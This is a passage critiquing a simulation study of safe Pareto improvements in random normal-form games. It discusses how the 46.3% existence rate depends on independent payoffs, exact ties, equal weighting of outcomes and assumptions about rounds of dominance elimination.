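Games with independent random payoffs make it easy to compare methods, but nobody has shown that real disputes resemble them. In *Run the GAMUT*, Nudelman, Wortman and colleagues collected 122 classes of games that researchers had considered realistic or interesting. They found that a table filled with uniform random numbers has probability zero of being a game from any of these classes. Many of the classes require some payoffs to be exactly equal, as in a symmetric Prisoner's Dilemma. When they tested algorithms for finding equilibria, performance on random games often predicted performance on other games poorly. Their tests did not involve SPIs, but the results are a reason not to read 46.3% as the chance that two parties in a real dispute could find one.

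Whether an SPI exists can depend on an exact tie. In Symmetric Chicken, for example, breaking a tie very slightly creates an SPI with a tiny gain. Random games never contain such ties, and the simulation counts any gain above one billionth, so the existence rates may include improvements too small to be worth negotiating.

Games that people design may also be harder to reduce. Alon and colleagues compared random 3 by 3 games with 86 symmetric games of the same size from six sets of laboratory experiments. Repeated removal of dominated actions left more actions in the laboratory games than in the random ones. If real disputes resemble the laboratory games, methods that rely on dominance would succeed less often than the simulation suggests. But researchers choose laboratory games to test theories, so those games are not a sample of real disputes either.

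The design's most questionable assumption is probably that the two players' payoffs are independent. In a constant-sum game, whatever one player gains the other loses, so no SPI of any kind exists. If both players always receive the same payoff, one outcome is best for both, and a simple SPI exists unless default play is certain to reach that outcome. Real conflicts can lie anywhere between these extremes, and the rates for independent payoffs cover only one point in that range. *Best-Response dynamics in two-person random games with correlated payoffs* (2022) reports that most earlier work on random games also assumes independence, and that correlation can change the results greatly. Large games with independent payoffs have about one pure equilibrium on average, but if the players' payoffs in each outcome are positively correlated, the average number grows without limit as the game gets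 larger.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld repeated the experiment on 70,000 games with payoffs from a standard normal distribution. The comparison between methods was similar, and the gains were larger, as expected when payoffs vary more. This is a weak test because whether one action strictly dominates another depends only on the order of the payoffs, so any continuous distribution of independent payoffs produces reducible games equally often under pure dominance. The existence of a utility-function SPI without payments also depends only on this order, so its rate could change only by chance. The test does show that the results for token games do not depend on the uniform distribution, but it does not cover correlated payoffs.

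The mean gains also depend on treating all outcomes of Ḡ as equally likely, which Sauerberg and Oesterheld describe as a rough proxy, since nobody knows the true distribution. In Asymmetric Chicken, equal weights put the chance of a crash at one in four and give a mean gain of 1.15. In the mixed equilibrium, the drivers crash only one time in 26, and the mean gain is 9/13, or about 0.69. If Player 1 would have dared and Player 2 would have swerved, the gain is zero. Equal weights may therefore exaggerate gains that come mainly from disasters the players usually avoid, but they do not affect the existence rates.

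Those rates still depend on the elimination and isomorphism assumptions. In Fudenberg and Liang's experiments, people usually found their equilibrium action when this took one or two rounds of elimination, but much less often when it took three or more. Alon and colleagues find that random 10 by 10 games that reduce to a single outcome take more than seven rounds on average to do so. A representative who stops after two rounds might play an action that the simulation has eliminated. The default outcome could then lie outside Ḡ, and an agreement that counts as an SPI in the simulation might leave someone worse off.
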